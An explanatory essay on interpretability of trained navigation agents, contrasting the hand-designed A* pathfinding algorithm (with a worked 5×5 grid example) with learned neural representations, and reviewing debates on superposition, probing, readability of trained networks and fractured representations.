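# Why learned internal representations resist design by hand: navigation and pathfinding in trained agents

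## How A* finds a path, and what a trained agent has instead

Pathfinding is the task of getting from one place to another through a space with obstacles, usually while minimising distance, time or effort. Route planners, warehouse robots and video game characters depend on it. Since the 1960s, programmers have mostly solved it with search algorithms, short procedures that explore a map in a fixed order and return a route. An artificial agent can also learn the skill through training. It acts in many mazes and receives a reward when it reaches the goal, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers in its neural network until it gets there reliably. No one writes the route-finding procedure or decides how the agent will internally represent the walls, the goal or the route. Interpretability researchers examine the trained network to find out what the agent has learned.

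A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard example of a pathfinding algorithm whose parts people understand, so comparing a trained agent with it helps show what the agent lacks.

### A* step by step

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) presented A* as a general method for finding lowest-cost paths, and listed maze navigation as one use. A* grew out of work on Shakey, an early mobile robot at Stanford. It operates on a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arcs, each with a cost. In a maze, every open square is a node, and an arc joins each pair of neighbouring open squares.

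For every node n that it reaches, the algorithm records the cost of the cheapest route found so far from the start to n. This number is g(n). It also computes h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal, which goes by the name of the heuristic. Their sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n), estimates the cost of a complete route through n. A pointer from n back to the previous node on its route lets the algorithm reconstruct the path at the end. The procedure itself is short:

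1. Put the start on a list of open nodes, meaning nodes that A* has reached but not yet expanded.
2. Take the node with the smallest f off the list.
3. If it is the goal, stop and follow the pointers back to the start.
4. Otherwise expand it: work out g for each neighbour by way of this node. If the neighbour is new, or the route is cheaper than the one on record, store the new g and pointer and put the neighbour on the list. Go back to step 2.

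This example uses a grid of five columns (x) and five rows (y), with row 1 at the top. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each move has length 1. The start S is at (1,3), the goal G is at (5,3), and a wall fills (3,2), (3,3) and (3,4).

```
        x=1   2   3   4   5
y=1      .    .   .   .   .
y=2      .    .   #   .   .
y=3      S    .   #   .   G
y=4      .    .   #   .   .
y=5      .    .   .   .   .
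```

Here h is the Manhattan distance, which is the difference in columns plus the difference in rows. At the start, h is 4, but the shortest path takes 8 moves because the agent has to go up or down two rows, cross four columns and return to its original row. When several squares share the smallest f, A* expands the one with the smallest h and, if those also tie, the one with the lower row number. The search then runs as follows.

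| Step | Square expanded | g | h | f | Squares added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,3) | 0 | 4 | 4 | (2,3) with f = 4; (1,2) and (1,4) with f = 6 |
| 2 | (2,3) | 1 | 3 | 4 | (2,2) and (2,4) with f = 6 |
| 3 | (2,2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | (2,1) with f = 8 |
| 4 | (2,4) | 2 | 4 | 6 | (2,5) with f = 8 |
| 5 | (1,2) | 1 | 5 | 6 | (1,1) with f = 8 |
| 6 | (1,4) | 1 | 5 | 6 | (1,5) with f = 8 |
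| 7 | (2,1) | 3 | 5 | 8 | (3,1) with f = 8 |
| 8 | (3,1) | 4 | 4 | 8 | (4,1) with f = 8 |
| 9 | (4,1) | 5 | 3 | 8 | (5,1) and (4,2) with f = 8 |
| 10 | (5,1) | 6 | 2 | 8 | (5,2) with f = 8 |
| 11 | (5,2) | 7 | 1 | 8 | (5,3) with f = 8 |
| 12 | (5,3) | 8 | 0 | 8 | none: this is the goal |

A* first heads straight for the goal and runs into the wall at step 2. Every remaining route requires a detour, so the estimate f rises from 4 to 6 and then to 8. Once the search rounds the top of the wall, f stays at 8 until it reaches the goal. The pointers give the route along the top row and down the fifth column.

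### What it means to reason about the algorithm

Each number in the table has a meaning that a person can state in a sentence and check by hand. This makes A* easy to follow and supports a proof that its answer is right.

The proof needs h to be admissible, meaning it never overestimates the remaining cost. Manhattan distance is admissible because walls can lengthen a route but never shorten it. Suppose the cheapest route costs C, and consider one such route while the search is still running. After step 1, A* has expanded at least one square on this route with the correct g, because the start has g = 0. When A* expanded the last such square along the route, it also computed the correct g for the next one, so that next square is on the open list with its true g. Its h is no larger than the true remaining cost, so its f is at most C. If A* were about to stop at the goal with a route that costs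 more than C, the goal's f would exceed C, because h is 0 there, and step 2 would have picked the other square instead. A* therefore cannot stop with a route that costs more than C. It also cannot run for ever on a finite grid. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael extend the argument to infinite graphs, provided a route to the goal exists and every arc costs at least some fixed positive amount.

The proof also shows why A* must not stop until the goal comes off the list, rather than when it first goes on. A* can also miss the cheapest route if it never returns an expanded node to the list after finding a cheaper route to that node. In the lecture notes *A\* Search*, Fleck gives a five-node graph on which this version reports a route of cost 6 although one of cost 5 exists, even with an admissible heuristic. The problem does not arise if the heuristic is consistent, meaning that h(m) is never greater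 than the cost of moving from m to a neighbour n plus h(n). Manhattan distance is consistent on the grid because each move costs 1 and changes the distance by 1, so A* never has to revisit a square there.

Someone who understands the procedure can also predict what an edit will do. Removing the wall at (3,3) must change the answer to 4, because it opens a straight route of four moves and h at the start rules out anything shorter. Blocking (3,1) in the original grid leaves the answer at 8, because a route of that length runs along the bottom row. If (3,5) is blocked as well, the list is empty after A* has expanded the ten squares on the left, which proves that there is no route. If the agent may also move diagonally at cost 1, Manhattan distance is no longer admissible (it gives 2 from (4,2) to the goal, which is one move away), so A* is no longer guaranteed to find a shortest path. Setting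 h to 0 everywhere keeps the guarantee, but A* then expands all 21 other open squares before the goal, compared with 11 in the table.

The guarantee covers only the graph, and a person has to supply the graph, the edge weights and the heuristic. If the graph is wrong, A* still finds the optimal route through that graph. A trained agent can start from less, often just an image of its surroundings.

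### What training produces

The usual trained counterpart is a neural network, which consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, which then stay fixed while the units' outputs, called activations, change with the input. A network that takes an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action is called a policy.

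In reinforcement learning, the weights come from trial and error. The agent acts, the environment sometimes returns a reward, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make actions more likely if they were followed by more reward than expected. Most methods discount later rewards, which favors short routes. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, a reward of 1 at the goal is worth about 0.43 after eight moves and 0.35 after ten. But the procedure contains no explicit description of routes and no instruction to compare them. The training is model-free if the agent has no explicit model of how the world responds to its actions. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent for 250 million moves on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets.

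Networks for grids and images usually use convolution. A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, across the grid and applies the same weights at every position. Its output is another grid of numbers, called a channel. Suppose one channel of the 5×5 example holds 1 on wall squares and 0 elsewhere. A 3×3 kernel with a weight of 1 in the middle of its right-hand column and 0 in the other eight places produces a new channel that holds 1 at (2,2), (2,3) and (2,4), and 0 everywhere else. A 1 in this channel means "wall immediately to the right". The kernel's meaning is plain because a person designed it, whereas training can produce any kernels that raise the reward.

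A 3×3 kernel covers only adjacent squares, so each application can carry information at most one square. Information about the goal at (5,3) therefore needs at least four applications to reach the start at (1,3). Designers can stack more layers or use recurrence, in which a network keeps some activations, its hidden state, and feeds them back into the same weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly reverse-engineers a Sokoban network that does both. The network has three recurrent convolutional layers with 32 channels each and runs through all three layers three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in sequence. The hidden state also persists from one move to the next, and a final stage, the policy head, turns it into a choice of action.

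Such a network may contain something that serves the same function as g, h or the open list, but it would have no label. A single convolution from 32 channels to 32 channels contains 32 × 32 kernels of nine weights each, or 9,216 weights, and each recurrent layer of the Sokoban network needs several convolutions. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the general situation in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

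### Why one unit can carry several meanings

Researchers sometimes find channels or units that stand for one thing, such as walls or the goal, but they also find many that respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the textbook example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

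One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network tracks, and the number of dimensions is the number of activations available to record it. The idea is that each feature is a direction in the space of activations, which need not line up with an individual unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed the effect in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a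 pentagon.

Suppose the five directions have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, with one pointing along the first axis. The first of the two numbers then responds to all five features, with strengths of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it has no single meaning. The directions also overlap. If only a neighbouring feature is present, the reading for the first feature is 0.31 when it should be 0. Subtracting 0.31 and setting negative results to zero removes this false reading, but it also lowers the reading from 1 to 0.69 when the feature is present. The correction fails if both neighbours are present at once, because their contributions add up to 0.62. This rarely happens when features are mostly absent, which is why sparsity makes the packing worthwhile.

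A network's units can each respond to several features without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by overlapping directions from which a single decoder can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy. The directions of two features can be at right angles, so they don't overlap, but at 45 degrees to the axes of the two units that carry them. Both units then respond to both features, and rotating the axes separates the features.

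It is uncertain how far all this applies to a navigator. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's hypotheses. A small navigator could still have overlapping features. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hollard and colleagues found that such features limited the accuracy of convolutional image classifiers with fewer than 1.5 million weights. There are also reasons to expect some clean channels. Non-linear functions that act on each unit separately encourage features to line up with units. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that rare features are the most likely to be in superposition, while frequent ones may need directions of their own. If that is right, the position of the goal should be among the easier things to find, because it matters on almost every move.

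### Reading a network and changing it

The standard tool for reading a network is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a chosen fact from the network's activations. A linear probe has one list of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies the activations by each list, adds up the products, and picks the answer with the highest total. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict in which direction, if any, their agent would next push a box off a given square. Their smallest probe took the 32 activations for that square and chose among five answers (up, down, left, right, never), which requires 160 weights. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

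A probe that predicts a fact well might be computing it rather than reading it from the network. If the fact follows easily from the visible layout of the maze, a probe can learn to compute it from any activations that preserve the layout. Bush and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw observation, as a baseline. If probes on the activations do much better than the baseline, this suggests that the network has done some of the computation. Keeping the probe small limits how much it can compute itself.

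Even a large gap does not show that the network uses what the probe finds. Activations can hold information that no later layer uses, as a by-product of another computation. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example in image networks that count objects. Probes could read the count very accurately from the final-layer activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations for others no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet swapping the activations changed the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) concludes, from interventions on separate features extracted from activations, that many of the features a probe weights heavily have little effect on behaviour.

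To find out what a network uses, researchers have to make a causal intervention, which means changing something and observing the effect. Ablation removes a component, for instance by setting its activations to zero. Patching replaces activations with those from another input. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations, often the average difference between two kinds of situation. The experimenter should have a prediction to test. For example, if a channel marks the goal, copying its high value to another corner of the grid should send the agent to that corner. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features, from saying that a feature is present up to explaining the network's computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this ranking, while claims near the top require an intervention with a measured effect on behaviour.

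Interventions can also mislead. Setting a channel to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, in which case the damage reveals little about what the channel normally does. Taufeeque and colleagues reduced this risk by erasing only a channel's memory of earlier moves and letting the network recompute the channel's value from the current observation. Barez and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind current language models, often hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy may change nothing even though the network relies on that information. They also warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once and produce the desired behaviour through an unintended mechanism. Even a successful intervention is evidence only about the inputs tested, whereas the proof for A* covers every grid.

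The two operations therefore work best together, and in a navigator they can give quite different results. When Taufeeque and colleagues tried to redirect the Sokoban agent's next move, they succeeded in 82.5 per cent of cases using a probe for box movements, but in only 20.7 per cent using a probe for the agent's own movements. This is perhaps partly because the agent follows its own planned path only when it is not pushing a box.

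## The argument that training yields algorithms nobody can read

Researchers need probes and interventions because nobody writes down what a network learns. Some people draw a stronger conclusion, that the algorithm inside a trained navigator lies beyond human design and human reasoning. The argument has four steps:

1. To navigate from raw observations, such as camera images, an agent needs knowledge that nobody knows how to write as a program.
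2. Training supplies this knowledge by adjusting the weights to raise a score.
3. The score does not depend on whether a person can read the weights.
4. The resulting algorithm therefore has no labelled parts to reason with.

Whether step 1 is true depends on the agent's input. It is false for a grid with marked walls and a marked goal, since A* solves that task in a few lines of code. It is more plausible for a camera image, because someone would first have to write a program that turns pixels into squares, walls and a goal. Step 3 holds whenever the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal.

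Step 4 is true in the narrow sense that training names nothing, but parts can exist without names. A kernel that detects a wall to the right would work the same way whether a person designed it or training produced it, and a person could still work out its role. To show that people cannot reason about the algorithm, the argument also needs the premise that most high-scoring networks have no such parts and that training does not favour the ones that do.

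### Writing, understanding and guaranteeing

People who make this argument often treat three claims as one: that nobody can write such an algorithm by hand, that nobody can understand it once training has produced it, and that nobody can guarantee it will work. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

Physiologists understand much about how a heart pumps blood, though none could build one from scratch. A programmer can understand A* completely and still have no guarantee of finding a shortest path, because the heuristic may overestimate or the map may be wrong.

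A network can even be guaranteed to work without anyone understanding how it does so. A 5×5 grid with one start, one goal and any pattern of walls allows about 5 billion mazes (25 × 24 placements of start and goal, times 2²³ patterns of walls on the other squares). If a small network has no memory and always chooses the same action for the same observation, a computer could test it on every one of these mazes. Reaching the goal whenever a route existed would prove that the network solves every solvable 5×5 maze. A 15×15 grid allows more than 10⁷¹ mazes, which is too many to test.

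### Flint: training as construction without factorization

The missing premise comes from Flint (2020), in *Search versus design*, an essay on how people come to trust the things they engineer. By "search" Flint means any process that tries many candidates and keeps those that score best, which includes the training of neural networks. (A* searches too, but it searches for a route through a maze and leaves its own procedure unchanged.)

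In Flint's model, design alternates between construction, which puts materials together until something works, and factorization, which rearranges the result into parts that a person can describe simply. A programmer who has written A* as one long function might move the code that lists a square's open neighbours into its own function. She can then forget how that code works and remember only what it returns. Flint calls an artifact paired with such a description an abstraction layer. The description has to be simple, meaning that it fits concepts the person already has, and accurate, so that relying on it causes no harm or surprise.

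Dividing a system into parts and building it depend on each other. If programmers divide it too little, they lose track of the details and end up with spaghetti code. If they divide it before they have built anything, they choose the wrong parts, because they learn what the problem is like by building.

Flint then defines a comprehensible artifact recursively, as an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible, with only a limited amount of "glue" between the parts and the whole. A car qualifies because its engine, transmission and chassis each have their own descriptions. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs does not qualify, because nobody can describe its parts in this way, even though a programmer can use it knowing only that it takes in an image and puts out a label. The same would be true of a navigator that people know only as something that takes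 in an observation and puts out an action.

Training alternates between making a small change to the weights and scoring the result, and no step rearranges the network into parts that people can describe. Flint argues that this process produces unwieldy results by default, because unwieldy artifacts are by far the most common kind. Most valid Python programs are spaghetti code, and readable networks are presumably a tiny subset of those an architecture allows. Even if training started with a readable network, each step would probably make it less readable.

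The argument depends on what proportion of high-scoring networks are readable, which Flint does not measure. Training moves in small steps from a particular starting point, and the architecture restricts where it can go, so it does not sample at random from all high-scoring networks. Convolution, for instance, forces a network to treat every position alike. Flint notes that trees and human bodies contain subsystems even though natural selection has never rewarded readability, and suggests that this is because the genome has limited capacity. Limiting the size of a network might have a similar effect.

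There is also evidence that people can read parts of trained networks. Flint discusses work by Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced how an image classifier assembles a car from wheels and windows. Flint argues that the years of labour behind such results show how hard it is to find the parts after training, and that this is a good reason to build readable systems from the outset. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody can find the parts. Flint also reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that a finite dataset cannot single out one best model, that many models will do about equally well, and that a readable one is likely to be among them. If Rudin is right, a network can be unreadable even though its task has a readable solution.

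The essay's main example is about guarantees. Suppose that a programmer who has never heard of sorting algorithms needs a program to sort lists of integers, and that a single wrong answer would kill many people. The conditions for training a network are ideal, because the programmer knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples, and understands the full range of inputs. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would refuse to deploy it, because the tests cover lists only up to some length and integers only up to some size, which leaves infinitely many cases untested.

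To gain confidence, Flint would watch integers pass through the layers, write pseudocode for larger and larger pieces, and finally check whether the whole was a correct sorting algorithm. The example leaves open the possibility of understanding a trained network, but shows that without that understanding, there is no basis for guaranteeing that the network works on unlimited inputs. Similarly, if nobody understands how a maze agent works, its success on every 15×15 test maze does not guarantee that it will solve a 25×25 maze.

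People can program a computer to sort. Flint's example of a task they can't program involves pictures of cats and dogs, and the essay has no comparable example about navigation.

### Sutton: the record of building in human knowledge

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argues against writing knowledge into AI programs by hand. Sutton describes a pattern that has occurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a field into their programs, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that uses cheaper computation overtakes their programs.

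In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. About 20 years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors for edges and simple shapes. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. He lists simple ways to think about space among the things to leave out.

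This record shows which methods performed best. It does not show that hand-written methods were impossible, and Sutton himself says they always helped in the short term. The chess example also makes it harder to infer anything about readability, because people wrote the program's search procedure and learning played little part in its victory. A* is likewise a general method that leaves the details of each maze to computation, so Sutton's lesson does not count against it. His objection would apply to a hand-written program for recognising walls and doors in a camera image, which is the part of navigation where step 1 of the argument is most plausible. Even there he allows some built-in structure, noting that modern vision networks still use convolution. He does not say whether people can understand or trust what a network has learned.

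### Wentworth: what labels contribute

Learned knowledge could also take the form of logical rules or a Bayes net (a diagram of variables linked by probabilities), and many people consider these forms easier to interpret than neural networks. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that this reputation comes from their labels.

His example is a small Bayes net in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either can wet the pavement, and wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics does not use these words, and a program would behave identically if random strings replaced them, so the net is less transparent than it looks. Someone who saw only the strings would have to find out what each variable tracks in the world, which is the same task researchers face with the units of a neural network. Labels can also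 mislead, because a variable called "tree" may not track trees. Flint's essay happens to record a small case of this. While writing a script, Flint took an error code in its conventional sense, as a permissions problem, and spent some time on the wrong fix because the service also returned that code for projects that did not exist yet.

Suppose an A* program used the names x1, x2 and x3 for g, h and f. A reader could soon recover their roles, because there are only three of them and the procedure that connects them is short. The optimality proof would still hold, since it needs only the fact that x2 never exceeds the true remaining cost. A* is therefore legible for reasons that have little to do with labels. Wentworth's point does apply to the map, because nothing in the program ensures that the node for (3,3) corresponds to a real wall.

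Commenters on the post raised related objections. One wrote that "deep learning is uninterpretable" is true only because of the word "learning", since a network is readable if a designer chooses the meaning of every unit in advance. Another pointed out that people at least know the inference procedure of a Bayes net. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference on some enormous Bayes net, they would count it as great progress, even with every variable still unlabelled. In a reply, apparently his own, Wentworth conceded that structured models may be more interpretable in degree, but said that structured models and neural networks share the central problem of matching internal parts to things in the world.

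Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed with the post but thought its title was too strong. He proposed comparing methods by their number of unlabelled parameters. A method that solves a problem with 5 is easier to interpret than one that needs 5,000, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither method is interpretable in practice.

A researcher in probabilistic programming answered that people have written very large models that remain understandable, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and an epidemic simulator. The game engine is relevant to navigation because it shows how much knowledge about space and movement people can write down. But designers specify where every object in the engine is, whereas an agent with a camera has to work that out. Byrnes replied that he was concerned about systems that learn a model of the whole world, from the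 colour of tyres to tricks for solving mathematical problems. He said such a model might be a billion times more complicated than the small models that researchers can read today.

### Mayer and Byrnes: modular addition

Byrnes made the same point against a proposal to avoid trained networks. Mayer (2024), in *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, suggests that people should design the algorithms of intelligence directly, so that they can reason about the result. The algorithms would stay fixed, and only the system's model of the world would change.

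Byrnes responded that the project is impractical if programmers have to write facts like "tires are black" into the source code, and that if they don't, a learning algorithm has to extract the facts from data. The result would then be a giant structure full of entries such as "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer answered that even this would be considerable progress, because people do not understand the internal structure of neural networks at all.

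Mayer used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, to show that the form of a system matters. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. A programmer can compute this in one line by adding the numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by 12. Mayer wrote that a neural network does it with Fourier transforms, which means it represents numbers through waves.

The clock face shows how such a method can work. Each number n becomes an angle of 30n degrees, so 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. Their sum is 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is the position of 2. A network can store each angle as a sine and a cosine and combine them through the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b and its counterpart for the sine. It can then score every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between 60° and 30c°. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87.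 If the network adds the scores from a second set of angles that turn five times as fast, the correct answer has a total score of 2 and no other answer has more than 1.

Mayer argued that this method would be harder to follow than the ordinary one even if someone wrote it out in Python. The example therefore supports the idea that training can produce a less legible algorithm than the task requires. But it is also evidence against the claim that nobody can understand what training produces, because people learned about the waves by examining a network. It doesn't rule out guarantees either. The identity holds for all angles, so anyone who confirmed that a network computes it accurately enough could prove the answers correct.

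Byrnes did not dispute the example but thought it unrepresentative, because one line of modular arithmetic contains no unlabelled parameters and any system able to do real tasks will have a vast number of them. He thought it more realistic to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to 5 million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python, he argued, would be only slightly easier to understand. Mayer replied that people can prove things about code more easily and can rewrite it into a clearer form without changing what it does. Byrnes thought the rewritten code would still be inscrutable, though less so, because the visual world is too complicated for any simple program to capture.

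Both sets of numbers are hypothetical, so they don't show how large the difference is. A network trained to navigate small mazes falls between the two examples. It has far more weights than anyone can inspect one by one, but the mazes contain little beyond walls, open squares, a goal and the agent.

Byrnes also observed that machine learning already has the division Mayer wants, since people write and understand both the learning algorithm and the procedure for running the network, and only the learned contents are obscure. This is correct, but it is of limited help with a model-free navigator, because the procedure people wrote for running the network is only arithmetic. If the agent compares routes at all, its method for doing so is part of the learned contents.

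### Limiting the depth of a search

The two also disagreed about what people gain when they do understand the procedure. Mayer's example was tree search, which examines possible sequences of actions up to a chosen length. If the system is plain code with loops, a programmer can reduce the number of iterations and know that the system will consider no plan longer than the limit. Mayer thought this gave much better control than limiting the computing power of a black-box network, where the effect on behaviour is hard to foresee.

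Byrnes answered that limiting depth does not help make a system safe, because nobody knows at what depth dangerous plans begin, and a dangerous plan may well be shorter than the intended one. In this respect, he argued, it is no better than limiting the computation of a black box.

Each of them is right about something, as the 5×5 grid with its wall shows. Suppose the square at (3,3) is a flower bed, which a robot can cross but should not. The route across it takes 4 moves, and the shortest detour takes 8. A search with a limit of 3 moves finds no route. With a limit from 4 to 7, it finds only routes across the flower bed, and with a limit of 8 or more, it finds both kinds. The guarantee Mayer describes is real, since no plan ever exceeds the limit, but a limit on length cannot exclude the route across the flower bed while keeping the detour.

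If the designers know which node stands for the flower bed, they can easily raise the cost of entering it above 5, and A* will take the detour. This requires them to understand the map as well as the search. When the map is learned and its entries have no labels, they again face the problem Wentworth described.

Byrnes applied the same reasoning to proofs in general, arguing that a proof about what an advanced AI will do in the real world would need a formal system that includes the real world, which we won't have. This argument about guarantees would hold even for a system that people had written themselves and understood completely. It has much less force for a navigator confined to a grid, because a few simple rules fully describe the grid.

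### Whether training produces more disorder than the task needs

If Flint's argument is right, training will miss the tidy solutions even when they exist. Testing this requires two networks that do the same thing, one of them known to be tidy. Kumar, Clune and colleagues found such pairs in the remains of Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures, and described them in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returned a colour. Visitors chose the pictures they liked, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. These networks are unusually easy to inspect because their inputs are just the points of an image, so one can draw any unit's activation over all possible inputs as a picture.

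Kumar and colleagues converted a Picbreeder network that draws a skull into a standard layered network that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights to reproduce the skull, using gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step. The two outputs look the same. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull do not match until the output layer.

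The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed one eye while the picture remained a skull. The same test on the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no recognisable meaning.

They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that ought to be independent interfere with one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which a single mechanism handles each regularity and independent mechanisms stay separate.

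To address the objection that the trained network might be just as tidy along directions that do not line up with its units, Kumar and colleagues looked at the directions in which the activations vary most, and also changed the weights along random directions. The disorder remained in both cases, and also when they trained networks with only ReLU units.

The cause of the difference is less clear. The Picbreeder network evolved from a small start, people chose its ancestors, and it became symmetric long before it became a skull. The trained network differs in all of these respects. Kumar and colleagues point to earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced larger networks than the originals when it had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. They take this as a sign that pursuing a fixed target may matter more than using gradient descent, and they expressly do not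 claim that every network trained by gradient descent must be fractured. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes repeating Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors. The network that produced a skull was much less fractured than the trained one, but it lacked separate controls for features such as the eyes and mouth. This comparison does not isolate the cause either, because it is still between an evolved network and one trained by gradient descent.

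Later experiments suggest that gradient descent can do better under the right conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network and retrained the remaining weights, and many of the units came out symmetric. They also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer. In one case this reduced 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard methods of removing weights produced equally small networks but not the clearer patterns. The number of layers also mattered, and the best number differed for each picture.

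To measure tidiness, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed the same object. A weight with almost no effect would pass this test, so a high score does not prove that the parts are well separated.

As a remedy, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to the training score in *Are UFOs Real?*. A second network learns to compress and reconstruct the activations of the first, and the first is penalized when its activations are hard to reconstruct. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had visibly more regular units.

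The researchers also tried the method on division modulo 97. A network with ordinary training fitted its examples in under 1,000 steps but did not solve the remaining problems until about step 79,000. In the median of eight runs, the penalty made the network solve them about 12 times sooner. Even the ordinary run, which had only a mild pressure towards small weights, gradually developed highly regular patterns. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every step of training leads away from order. However, regular patterns can still be hard to read. A method based on waves is very regular, but recognising it takes some mathematics.

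Such disorder may also cause practical problems. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, built networks by hand for the function |x|, which turns negative numbers positive. Two ReLU units, one for x and one for −x, are enough if their outputs are added and multiplied by a weight k. Changing k alters the slope on both sides at once. Most networks that learn the function from examples have no such weight, and they give wrong outputs outside the range of the examples. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly retrained both kinds of network towards a new slope and back, using only positive inputs. The hand-built networks kept their accuracy on negative inputs much better, although too large a change of slope could still break them. Lehman and Stanley also co-wrote the original hypothesis and the work on division, so the evidence on these points comes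 largely from one circle of researchers.

None of these experiments involved an agent or a maze. The skull network learned a single picture, while a navigator trains on many mazes, and Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more varied data would unify a fractured network or fragment it further. As a warning, they cite a network trained on the board game Othello, which tracked the state of the board with a large collection of local rules. One rule applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. A navigator could likewise learn separate rules for separate corners of the maze. Convolution makes this less likely, because the same kernels apply at every square. But a convolutional network can still learn unrelated kernels for leftward and rightward routes, whereas a programmer would write one rule for both.

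## How trained agents represent where they are

Rules for moving left or right only help an agent that can tell where it is and what surrounds it. A* doesn't need to determine this, because a person supplies its graph. A trained agent often starts in a building it has never visited, with only its sensor readings, so it has to build any map it uses.

### What a map in memory has to do

To replace the graph, the agent's memory would have to track its position, record obstacles as it meets them, and support shortcuts along routes it has never travelled. The simplest way to track position is path integration, which means adding up one's own movements. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) describes a hand-coded agent that does this with two counters, one for each axis of a grid. A move to the right adds 1 to the horizontal counter, and a move to the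 left subtracts 1. The agent sees only the squares next to it. Each day it has to get from its home to some food, and overnight some barriers disappear and others appear.

The map this agent builds is always somewhat wrong. It covers only the places where the agent has been, and some of its barriers are out of date. Moves also misfire occasionally, so the counters the agent uses to estimate its position become less accurate over the day. Even so, planning with the map in difficult grids could get the agent to the food in less than a twentieth of the steps that simpler agents needed, as long as the barriers did not change too fast and the position estimate was not too poor.

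Anyone can look up the counters and barriers in a hand-written agent, but researchers have to infer whether a trained network has anything similar. They can use probes and interventions, and they can also watch whether the agent takes shortcuts. Suppose an agent in the 5×5 maze walks to (2,3), bumps into the wall, returns to the start and then takes the top row to the goal. An agent that has stored only a list of its moves will repeat the trip to the wall next time, while one that has stored a map can skip it.

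### Blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) removed almost everything an agent could use instead of a map. Their agents move through digital copies of real houses without vision, touch or hearing. At each step, an agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. To succeed, it must stop within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. The network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, and its memory has no grid-like layout. The reward depends only on getting closer to the goal and reaching it.

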